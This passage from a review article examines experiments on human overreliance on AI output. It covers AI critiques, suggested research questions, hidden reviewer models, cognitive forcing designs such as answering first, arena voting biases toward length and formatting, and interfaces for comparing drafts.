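Comparing the columns isolates the critiques' effect. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per row, which would make the total gain six right answers out of 256, and all of that gain could be chance. Wen and colleagues see these results as encouraging because people with critiques were usually more accurate than the AI's own critiques, but that comparison doesn't show how much the critiques helped.

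### When people research the AI's answer

A model can also suggest questions for the user to investigate, without claiming that the draft has a fault. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* after re-examining an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions more accurately than people alone or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

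Recchia and colleagues found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. This could be because people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

A hypothetical example shows how well that strategy can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 47.5%. A model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. If the person accepts the model's answers to the questions they don't know, they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%. They beat the model without evaluating any of its answers. But this advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

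The message counts are only indirect evidence for this explanation, because people probably send more messages about harder questions. On questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

The team's preliminary experiment therefore used questions that few participants could answer unaided. Each of 192 people answered four questions, with two options each, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could chat with GPT-3.5, which the researchers knew would get three of the four right when asked directly. Half of the participants first read a one-turn debate in which GPT-3.5 argued for both answers.

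| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before using the model | 55% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
| People who first read a one-turn debate, then questioned it | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

People who only questioned the model did significantly worse than they would have by accepting its answers (p = 0.003). Those who also read the debate did about as well as the model. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that the debate made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave them worse Brier scores overall (0.376 against 0.329). Questioning sometimes exposed an error. Participants overruled a wrong model answer in 72 conversations. In 40 of these, they had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation.

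The main experiment gave people far more time. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions over several weeks, on much the same subjects. For each question, participants went through these steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each answer was right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always. (It was right on 75% of the questions.) Half of the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.
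3. They revised their estimate.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, then gave a final estimate.

People with the research questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.19). The research questions made accuracy slightly but significantly worse among the 67 people in the first wave of recruitment, but had no such effect among the 39 in the second. They did not reduce how far people moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers, but they did reduce how far people moved towards its right ones.

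Both groups did about 16 hours of research per person and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. Their research also made them more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. One participant who became surer of a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another checked whether the findings "aligned with ai answer" and concluded that they did.

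Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. That is plausible, but some increase in confidence would be reasonable when research turns up no problem. Suppose GPT-4's answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer one time in five. If the research finds nothing wrong, the chance that the answer is right rises to 79%, so a sensible person would become slightly surer of some wrong answers. The experiment had no group that did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, so it could not show how much the answer influenced the search.

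Part of the problem was the quality of the research questions that GPT-4 suggested. For the 12 test questions it got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those it had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. A current model might well write better research questions, but they would still leave most of the work to the user, whereas the CriticGPT comment about the folder identified the fault and gave the reason it mattered. In law or surgery, a non-expert may not recognise the decisive fact even after finding it.

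### Critiques that work out of sight

The critique can also go to another model instead of the user. Microsoft's blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes this approach in Critique, a feature of the Researcher tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot. One model plans the research and writes a draft. A second model then checks the sources, looks for gaps, requires a citation for every key claim and produces an improved report, which the user receives.

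Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in ten fields, and reports a gain of 7.0 points and an improvement of 13.88% over Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the benchmark's original paper. A comparison with Microsoft's own single-model Researcher is a better measure of the reviewer's effect. Critique improved breadth and depth of analysis by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58. The overall improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten fields.

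The AI judge, GPT-5.2, scored each report against a list of criteria. Critique uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the judge may share some of the reviewer's preferences and miss some of the same errors. Part of the gain could come from Critique's extra computation, since Microsoft doesn't report giving the single-model version the same amount. In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, choosing the best of eight fresh answers worked about as well as revising one answer with a carefully selected critique.

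The DRACO score measures the quality of the report, not how well readers judge it, and a better report could even lead readers to let more errors through. Suppose an office worker can check a figure in 4 minutes or spend 60 minutes correcting a mistake later. If 10% of figures are wrong, skipping a check loses 6 minutes on average, so the worker checks every figure and catches every error. If a hidden critique cuts the error rate to 6%, the expected loss falls to 3.6 minutes, less than the time a check takes, so the worker stops checking. This saves a little time on average, but 6% of the figures that go into the worker's own report are now wrong.

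That may be an acceptable trade if errors only waste time, but it is a poor one if they can hurt someone else, because the worker doesn't factor in that harm. With a visible critique, the user at least knows where to look, while a revised report can hide the reviewer's doubts. Microsoft could show readers which claims the reviewer had changed or found poorly supported, though its tests don't cover whether this would improve their judgement.

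*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined AI-written code changes in popular open-source projects. Of the 12,975 that received at least one review, 59% had reviews only from AI agents, although some maintainers may have read the code without commenting.

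## Asking users to judge or critique before they accept

A user can accept a draft without reading the critique beside it. Some interfaces make this harder by requiring users to take a step, such as giving their own answer, before they can see or accept the AI's. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing.

The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and enforced pauses help keep doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They argue that people seldom assess each suggestion and instead act on a general view of how competent the AI is. Requiring a step before users can accept a suggestion interrupts this habit, whereas an explanation may simply make the AI seem more competent.

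### What each step asks of the user

| Required step | Cause of overreliance it targets | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Taking the AI's answer as the starting point | The work of answering every question, even when the AI is right |
| Wait for the AI's answer | Accepting before forming any view | Lost time on every question |
| Ask to see the AI's answer | Reading advice passively because it is there | A click, and missed good advice if the user never asks |
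| Name the AI's assumptions | Accepting a plan because it reads well | Close reading of the plan |
| Look for errors | Noticing only what supports the answer | A search that usually finds nothing |
| Give reasons for a choice | Accepting by default | Writing, often about answers that were fine |

Naming assumptions works like a critique, since it can show the user where to check. Buçinca and colleagues also expected users to engage more with a suggestion they had asked to see, because people sometimes resist unrequested advice that contradicts their own idea. As with second opinions on request, though, users may not ask when they most need to.

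### The first test with AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals. Participants had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrate.

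Two ordinary displays showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three other designs forced some thought. One made people answer before seeing the suggestion, one showed a 30-second message saying the AI was processing the image, and one hid the suggestion until people clicked a button.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
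|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance by 16 percentage points but left overall accuracy unchanged. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. People with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals the AI got wrong, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to its wrong advice.

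The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Only about 44 people used each design, and each person saw three wrong suggestions per design, so the experiment can't show which design works best.

The paper is often cited for a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity, which rests mainly on a correlation. When the AI was wrong, performance was worse where people reported trusting and liking the system more. That could reflect differences between people as well as between designs, since someone who trusts an AI will probably both enjoy using it and follow its mistakes. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they were not significantly less keen to use them (3.62 against 3.78).

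Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, with both ingredients right, from 2% to 11% in the high group. In the low group it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Forcing may widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't, but the evidence is weak because the groups gained almost equally in choosing which ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The high group trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary displays, while the low group rated them about the same.

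With the ordinary displays in this experiment, people with a high need for cognition followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people with a low need for cognition, partly because the low group made more mistakes of their own. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, cite the experiment for the claim that people with a low need for cognition overrely more.

### Does answering first lock in mistakes?

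People who have committed to an answer may defend it, so asking users to answer first could replace anchoring on the AI's answer with anchoring on their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output from the start. The others recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the output and could revise.

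Participants who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, though disagreement ought to be a reason to seek one. They took no longer than the other group but found the AI less useful.

The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, which should have favoured the group that saw its output first. That group did only slightly better, because it also accepted more of the AI's errors. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings. The sample was small, at 19 people, and the researchers had chosen X-rays on which experts disagreed.

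Experts may be especially reluctant to revise their first answers. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises studies in which experts who answered first used AI advice less, even when the AI was more accurate. Fogliato and colleagues cite work by Kirkebøen and colleagues in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though their outcomes were better. Among non-experts, Green and Chen found marginal gains from answering first, and an earlier experiment by Fogliato and others found no difference.

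Despite this objection, a first answer gives users something to compare with the AI's, which can help when the two differ. For example, if a user gets 60 of 100 two-option questions right, the AI gets 80 right, and their errors are independent, they will on average disagree on 44 questions, including 12 of the 20 the AI gets wrong.

| What the user does after a disagreement | Final answers right |
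|---|---|
| Keeps their own answer | 60 |
| Takes the AI's answer | 80 |
| Checks, and finds the right answer | 92 |

Answering first lets this user catch most of the AI's errors with 44 checks instead of 100. The other eight errors get through because the user has made the same mistake. The comparison helps only if the user can check the answers. Someone who can't, and who sticks to their first answer as the radiologists tended to, would do better to follow the AI.

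An interface might avoid some of the stubbornness by not recording the user's first answer. During the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, people could form a hypothesis without committing to it, and Buçinca and colleagues expected them to test the AI's explanation against it. Their data can't show whether people give up a private guess more easily than a recorded one.

### When answering first is not enough

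Participants in judge-advisor experiments answer before they see any advice, yet many still accept wrong advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested whether changing the advice would help. They gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. After answering, each person read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the reasoning questions, the advice was right half the time.

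One group read ordinary advice, a second read the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third read it with uncertain words highlighted. The fourth group read advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves. The table covers reasoning questions on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Advice | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
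|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Every change to the advice lowered overreliance, though the drop for the reminder was borderline significant. Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated also seemed to make people rely less on good advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

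The researchers measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. Only the reminder raised this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), and only on the reasoning questions. The researchers made a dozen such comparisons across the two tasks, so one result at that significance level could easily be chance.

The bonus scheme may have increased switching in every group. Participants could earn money for both their first and final answers, which gave unsure participants a reason to choose a different option the second time.

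The jar experiment shows how a forcing step can demand too much effort. The researchers hid the AI's answer by removing the last step of its calculation. The share of people who moved their estimates at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and towards bad advice from 85% to 57%. The time people spent on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, nearly doubled. Some people may have decided that the advice wasn't worth the effort of finishing the calculation.

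People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had decided well. On the reasoning questions, confidence rose more after people wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. The reminder helped in one respect, because with it, people who switched to a wrong answer gained less confidence than those who switched to a right one.

### Questioning the AI's plan

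Many AI tools now show a plan before they produce a long document. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking people questions about the plan helps them find its faults. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts from GPT-4o for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one had irrelevant steps.

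Participants rated how close the work was to ready, answered the question assigned to their group, then rated it again and wrote feedback. The groups were:

- Assumptions (45 people): choose at least one step in the plan and say what the AI had taken for granted.
- What-if (50 people): pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.
- Both questions, one after the other (59 people).
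- No question (60 people).

One step in the plan for a library notice was to open with an engaging sentence. For the assumptions question, participants could choose one of two premises or write their own. The sensible premise was that members are more likely to read a notice with a clear, appealing summary at the top.

The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the what-if group the most, a significant difference. But the assumptions group did not differ significantly from the group that was asked no question, so the paper's conclusion that the question reduced overreliance is stronger than this comparison supports.

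The paper's appendix adds to the doubt. After adjusting for the task and participants' traits, accuracy is 33% with the assumptions question, 52% with no question and 58% with the what-if question, the reverse of the main results. In the same analysis, people do better on the faulty drafts, although in the raw results they do worse. The simplest explanation is that the codes for right and wrong feedback were swapped, in which case the adjusted figures would be 67%, 48% and 42%. Even then, the difference between the assumptions question and no question is clear in one of the appendix's tests (p = 0.002) but not in another that corrects for multiple comparisons (p = 0.33).

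Answering both questions brought no clear benefit over answering one, but participants rated the pair most helpful. They also found answering both more mentally demanding than answering the assumptions question alone. Participants in all four groups reported about the same total workload for the tasks.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the assumptions question might work. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. Prompted by the question, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source. Another participant called the question "more annoying than helpful". *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites separate evidence that questions designed to make users reason about a model's answer can help them spot flawed claims.

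Such questions may have a larger effect in ordinary use than in the experiment. All participants, including the group shown no question, had to write feedback and could earn a bonus for doing it well, so they were already looking for errors. An office worker who plans to paste in a draft hasn't been told to give feedback on it.

### When only disagreement takes work

A required step can make overreliance worse if it applies only to users who reject the AI's answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants saw each figure presented as "according to the AI", although the researchers had written it, and judged whether it was correct. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong to reject it, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

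People who had to supply a correction missed more real errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. So the requirement made people more inclined to accept figures without making them better at judging them.

In terms of the checking rule, having to make a correction makes finding an error more work, while accepting still takes one click. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the figures and others correct them. An interface for a single user could instead ask for a short reason for either accepting or rejecting, which would make the effort more equal. None of the experiments described here tested that.

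People can't make up for missing knowledge by trying harder. They caught 82% of the errors that involved a misspelt or invented number and about 77% of those that gave the figure for the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed too hard to win, or that people were already doing their best. Paying people for accuracy had more effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), making them more likely to overrule an AI and more accurate when they had its advice.

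That research also tested people's willingness to admit they didn't know, because participants could decline to answer. In one experiment, AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 35% to 1%. With money at stake, it cut them from 39% to 7%. An interface that asked for a first answer could offer "I don't know" as an option and show that response again beside the AI's answer. Users then wouldn't have to guess, and would be reminded that they had been unsure before they saw the AI's answer.

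### After the novelty wears off

The experiments with online participants lasted about ten minutes to an hour, so they mostly measure people's first encounters with a forcing step. Regular users may learn to type any answer to get past the first screen, or to read something else during the wait. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people stop noticing a warning that is usually unfounded. They suggest varying a reminder's wording and position, or showing it only when errors are especially likely. Beck and colleagues raise a similar concern that required corrections might put people off more as a long task goes on.

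These experiments also do not show whether people keep checking once the forcing step is removed. The meal experiment could have provided some evidence, because participants used two designs in turn. Some would have used a forcing design first and an ordinary display second, but Buçinca and colleagues do not report whether those people later resisted more of the wrong suggestions. A proper test would give people a forcing design for several weeks, remove it without warning, and compare them with people who had never used it.

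Even if the effect lasts, the step may not be worth the time on every question. Suppose an office worker's tool imposes a 30-second wait, and the wait lowers the share of wrong answers accepted from 64% to 48%, as the forcing designs did for the choice of ingredient. If 10% of answers are wrong and each accepted error wastes an hour, the wait saves 0.16 × 0.10 × 60 = 0.96 minutes per answer, nearly twice the time it takes. If 5% are wrong, it saves 0.48 minutes, slightly less than it takes. These figures don't count any correct answers the worker rejects because of the wait.

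Buçinca and colleagues propose making users stop and think only in the few cases where this is likely to improve the decision, using the AI's uncertainty as one of the signals. This would spare users most of the irritation, and the interruptions might lose their novelty more slowly. But when the model makes an error consistently, users could still accept it without being prompted to think.

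## How people compare drafts and choose between them

Showing several drafts on one screen also makes the user choose between them before accepting an answer. Ideally, the user reads every draft, notices where they differ, works out which differences matter, and then chooses a draft or merges the best parts. But a user can also just glance at them all and take the one that looks best.

Most of the evidence on how people choose between drafts comes from arenas, websites where a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better one. Arenas exist to rank models, so voters don't have to act on the answer they prefer, and many of their questions have no single right answer. Still, they record far more choices than a laboratory experiment could.

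### Reading both drafts

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, report that the median answer on Compar:IA, the French government's arena, was 691 tokens long, or perhaps 500 words. Reading a pair carefully therefore takes about four minutes, and the office worker could have checked the doubtful figure directly in that time.

The arena's operators warn in *compar:IA* (2026) that some users may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting instead. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, ran a smaller arena and counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. This and other checks removed 394 of 1,685 votes in the first round, so up to 23% of votes may have been too hasty.

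People choosing between two answers on a screen don't seem to favour the first, as they would if they stopped at the first acceptable draft. The first answer won 49.94% of about 137,000 French votes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates that moving an answer to the right-hand side changes its chance of winning by only about half a percentage point. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing by language models, voters slightly favoured the second option (43.6% against 39.2%).

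These figures don't prove that people read both drafts, since someone who chose purely by appearance would show no position bias either. They also come from sites that prompt users to compare drafts. Bard showed one draft and hid the others behind a button, and many users of such a design may never open a second one.

### What makes a draft win

Fradkin and colleagues used about 115,000 votes from Arena, the best-known of these sites, cast in 2024 and 2025. A separate AI model scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affects a vote when everything else they measured stays the same. For a voter with average tastes, their estimates imply the following:

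| Difference from an otherwise identical answer | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy score of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer (roughly three times as long) | 60% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Assertive wording | 49% |
| Tentative wording | 48% |

Accuracy affects people's choices most when one answer is bad. By the same estimates, people prefer a perfect answer to an equally long one that scores 3 about 79% of the time. If the bad answer is one standard deviation longer, they still prefer the perfect one 71% of the time. But they are no more likely to choose a perfect answer than a longer one that scores 6. Comparing drafts therefore seems to help people reject plainly bad answers more than it helps them reject answers with a few errors, which users are more likely to accept by mistake.

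Voters may be somewhat more sensitive to accuracy than estimated, because errors in the scores would lower the estimates. When a second AI model rescored some of the answers, it often disagreed with the first about those in the middle of the scale.

Length has a larger effect in raw vote counts, which don't adjust for quality. In Huang and colleagues' arena, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of this preference was surely reasonable, since a fifth of the lowest-rated model's answers were under 150 characters, which would leave many questions half answered.

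After adjusting for which model wrote each answer and for other features of the text, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation difference in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning in the French votes. The same difference in the use of bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds. These effects are small, equivalent to moving from a 50% chance of winning to 52% or 53%, but they can add up over many votes. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th on raw votes and first after an adjustment for length and formatting.

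The adjusted ranking agreed no better than the original with independent tests of the models' abilities, so it may not be more accurate. Good models may format their answers well because that makes the answers clearer. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that only an experiment that changed the formatting while keeping the content fixed could show whether formatting itself affects people's choices.

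The preference for bold text fell from 15.8% higher odds after one question to 3.1% after several. People who keep asking questions may learn enough about the answers to stop judging them by appearance. They may also have been more careful to begin with, since users decide whether to continue the conversation.

Length also affects experts' choices. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three levels of quality for 30 tasks, and practising lawyers judged them. The lawyers put the drafts in the intended order 66.9% of the time when comparing two drafts and 54.2% when scoring each one against a list of criteria, and comparing took less than half as long. This is some of the best evidence for showing drafts side by side. But when the researchers reversed the drafts' lengths, the better draft's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. They caution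 that this drop could reflect either a bias towards length or a judgement of quality, since a shorter legal memo may leave out something important.

People may not realise how much length sways them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI answers with what they rewarded in their ratings. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although the survey of priorities had not included it. When participants gave feedback in their own words, 32% praised detail and 12% praised brevity.

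People do not always prefer longer answers. In *SocialArena*, the winning answer was longer only 51% of the time. Voters had to follow detailed criteria and justify every choice. Requiring the same in an interface might help, but these requirements may not explain the result, because the answers were short and differed by only 14 tokens on average, so voters had little extra length to prefer.

Studies disagree about how citations affect people's choices. *Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that search the web, reports that users favoured answers with more citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that on SciArena, a similar site for scientific questions, more citations made an answer slightly less likely to win and length made no significant difference. People who know a field may be less impressed by a long list of references, though the sites differ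 in other ways.

A confident tone did not help an answer win in the Arena estimates, but it may make errors harder to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested single explanations and found that confident wording cut the odds of people noticing a reasoning error by about 40%, but did not change how often they agreed with the model or how much they trusted it. A conflicting second draft might draw attention to the error, but only if the reader noticed the conflict.

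### Tools that show where drafts differ

A reader can easily miss a small difference between two long texts, and with ten texts the task is much harder. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, designed an interface at Harvard that does some of the matching. It keeps the full text of every draft and marks the parts that correspond. Its main method, Positional Diction Clustering, works as follows:

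1. The software splits every draft into sentences and puts each sentence in a group of its own.
2. For every pair of sentences, it counts the words they share and divides by their combined length.
3. Starting with the most similar pair, it merges two groups if the sentences are similar enough and come at about the same point in their drafts. At least 70% of the sentences in the merged group must come from different drafts.
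4. It gives all the sentences in a group the same colour.

Suppose one draft of the sibling puzzle contains "The woman with an elder brother is Keira" and another has the same sentence with "Clarissa". The sentences share seven of their eight words. A standard formula for this kind of overlap, of which Gero and colleagues use a variant, gives

2 × 7 ÷ (8 + 8) = 0.875

This is close to the maximum of 1, so the two sentences would very probably get the same colour, even though they contradict each other. One participant used the colours to save time: "If I saw a similar sentence highlighted then I didn't read the sentence completely". A reader who does this could miss the one word that changes the meaning.

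Another view in the same interface avoids this problem by listing matching sentences one under the other and greying out words that repeat the line above, so "Clarissa" would stand out in dark text. However, readers see the sentences out of context. A participant who was examining answers about trademark law felt she couldn't tell what a sentence meant without the text around it.

Gero and colleagues compared their interface with a plain list of drafts in a study of 24 graduate students. In one task, participants chose among nine rewrites of an email, such as a request for a recommendation letter, and edited their choice. The interface did not significantly affect how long they took or how willing they were to send the email. Everyone was already happy with their email, so there was little room to improve.

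In the other task, participants looked for differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They found significantly more differences with the new interface, although they spent longer looking (9.7 minutes versus 8.8). With the plain list, many forgot what they had concluded about one model by the time they had scrolled to the other. Participants rated the mental workload of the two interfaces about the same, but they strongly preferred the new one and found it less overwhelming.

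The tool helped people notice differences among 50 drafts but helped little with nine. Interfaces for general users are unlikely to show 50, but people who test AI systems do read that many. One case-study participant discovered that a prompt failed once in 50 attempts, which would have broken the web application she was building. The coloured highlighting worked poorly for poems and stories, because almost nothing matched, and for nearly identical drafts, because the software highlighted so much that the groups were hard to see.

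The experiment did not test whether people chose a more accurate draft, which also depends on knowing, or looking up, which version is right.

### A summary of the differences

Microsoft's Council, released in March 2026, uses one AI model to compare reports written by two others. When a user asks a question in Researcher, the research tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a model from OpenAI and a model from Anthropic each write a complete report with citations. In Microsoft's announcement, gauravanand explains that a third model, called the judge, then reads both reports and writes a cover letter. The letter sets out where the reports agree, where they diverge (including differences in size, framing or interpretation) and what each contributes that the other lacks. The user can still open both reports in full.

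A cover letter that summarises two long reports can help because few people will compare them line by line. If one report puts a market at $4 billion and the other at $7 billion, the letter can show the two figures together so the user knows what to check. It can also match statements that mean the same thing in different words, which Positional Diction Clustering can't do.

The argument against the judge's letter is that the user is again reading one fluent text by one model. A busy reader may stop after the letter, and the two reports underneath then protect that reader only to the extent that the judge has described them accurately. If the judge overlooks a conflict, the user has more reason to believe that the reports agree than if they had seen no letter. A list of points of agreement may be especially persuasive because people readily follow a unanimous panel, even though two models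 can easily share an error.

The judge may also have biases that human readers lack. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared people's choices between two answers with those of three language models. People chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. All three models chose it more often than the first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so over 60% of the time. This bias may matter less for Council's judge, which describes two reports instead of voting for one, but the order could still affect which report is presented as the main account in the letter. Microsoft could check this by running the judge a second time with the order reversed.

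Microsoft's user guide says people can compare the reports quickly and choose or combine them "with higher confidence". Higher confidence helps only if people also choose better. Neither the guide nor the announcement reports a test of Council or of readers' decisions. The announcement's benchmark results are for Critique.

A useful test would be to plant an error in one of the two reports, or the same error in both, and ask people to make a decision that depends on it. Some people would get the cover letter with the reports, and others would get only the reports. The letter should help when one report is wrong, but it might make people more confident in the mistake when both are.

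### Drafts as raw material for writing

An email or a story may have many good drafts and no right one, so accuracy is the wrong measure. The question is whether seeing several drafts gives writers more ideas or limits them to the options on the screen.

*ABScribe* (Reza, Laundry and colleagues, 2024) draws on a principle from design that considering several alternatives at once, ideally five or more, keeps people from fixating on their first idea and makes them less likely to overrate any one option. Its editor stores alternative versions of a passage in the same place in the document. The writer hovers over a row of buttons to see each version in context, and can turn an instruction such as "make this shorter" into a button to reuse elsewhere.

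Twelve writers tried both ABScribe and a more common set-up, an editor with GPT-4 built in and a chatbot beside it. They reported a lower workload with ABScribe (by 1.20 standard deviations) and rated the revision process much more highly (by 2.41). These effects are large, but the study was small and both measures are the writers' own ratings. The ratings show that ABScribe made alternatives easier to manage, but they don't measure the quality of the writing or the variety of the ideas.

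How much variety extra drafts add depends on how often the model produces an idea. If an idea appears in a fraction *p* of the model's drafts, the chance that at least one of *n* drafts contains it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An idea that appears in 20% of drafts has a 67% chance of appearing at least once in five drafts and an 89% chance in ten. An idea that appears in 1% of drafts has only about a 10% chance of appearing in ten. Extra drafts therefore show the writer more of the model's common ideas but few of its rarer ones.

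The opposite worry is that seeing any draft leads people to write something similar. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to read a short story by O. Henry and complete an analytical and a creative writing task about it. Those who got help saw a complete AI-written answer for the analytical task, but only key points and a suggested structure for the creative one. The researchers measured how closely each person's text resembled the suggestion, whether or not that person had seen it.

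One measure was the number of distinct words the two texts shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. In the analytical task, this ratio rose from 0.104 without the suggestion to 0.128 with it. If both texts had 150 distinct words, they would share about 28 words without the suggestion and 34 with it. Sentence structure and emotional tone also moved closer to the suggestion, but similarity of meaning did not rise significantly. In the creative task, only tone changed significantly.

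These effects are modest and mostly concern expression. However, 28 of the 47 participants thought they would have answered differently without the suggestion, and about half of those mentioned different ideas or content. The outline may have influenced people less than the full answer because it left more for them to write, but the two were given for different tasks, which could also explain the difference. Borrowing a good phrase is not necessarily a mistake, and Welzel and Vincent, who checked that the suggestions contained no errors, describe what they measured as adoption rather than overreliance.

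They also built an editor with bars that show, as a person types, how closely the text resembles the AI's. Of the four students who tried it, one worked to keep the bars low, but another looked at them and decided, "I could rely more on it".

Everyone with help saw a single suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether several drafts would have pulled people less strongly or just in more directions. Reza and colleagues cite Buschek and colleagues, who found that suggesting several phrases at once helped writers come up with ideas but made them less efficient. They also cite Dang and colleagues, who found that people tended to choose among suggestions instead of writing their own instructions to the model, because choosing took less effort. A writer who does that may never ask for an idea that is missing from all the drafts. An interface could have writers note their own ideas before they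 see any drafts, much as other designs have people give an answer first.
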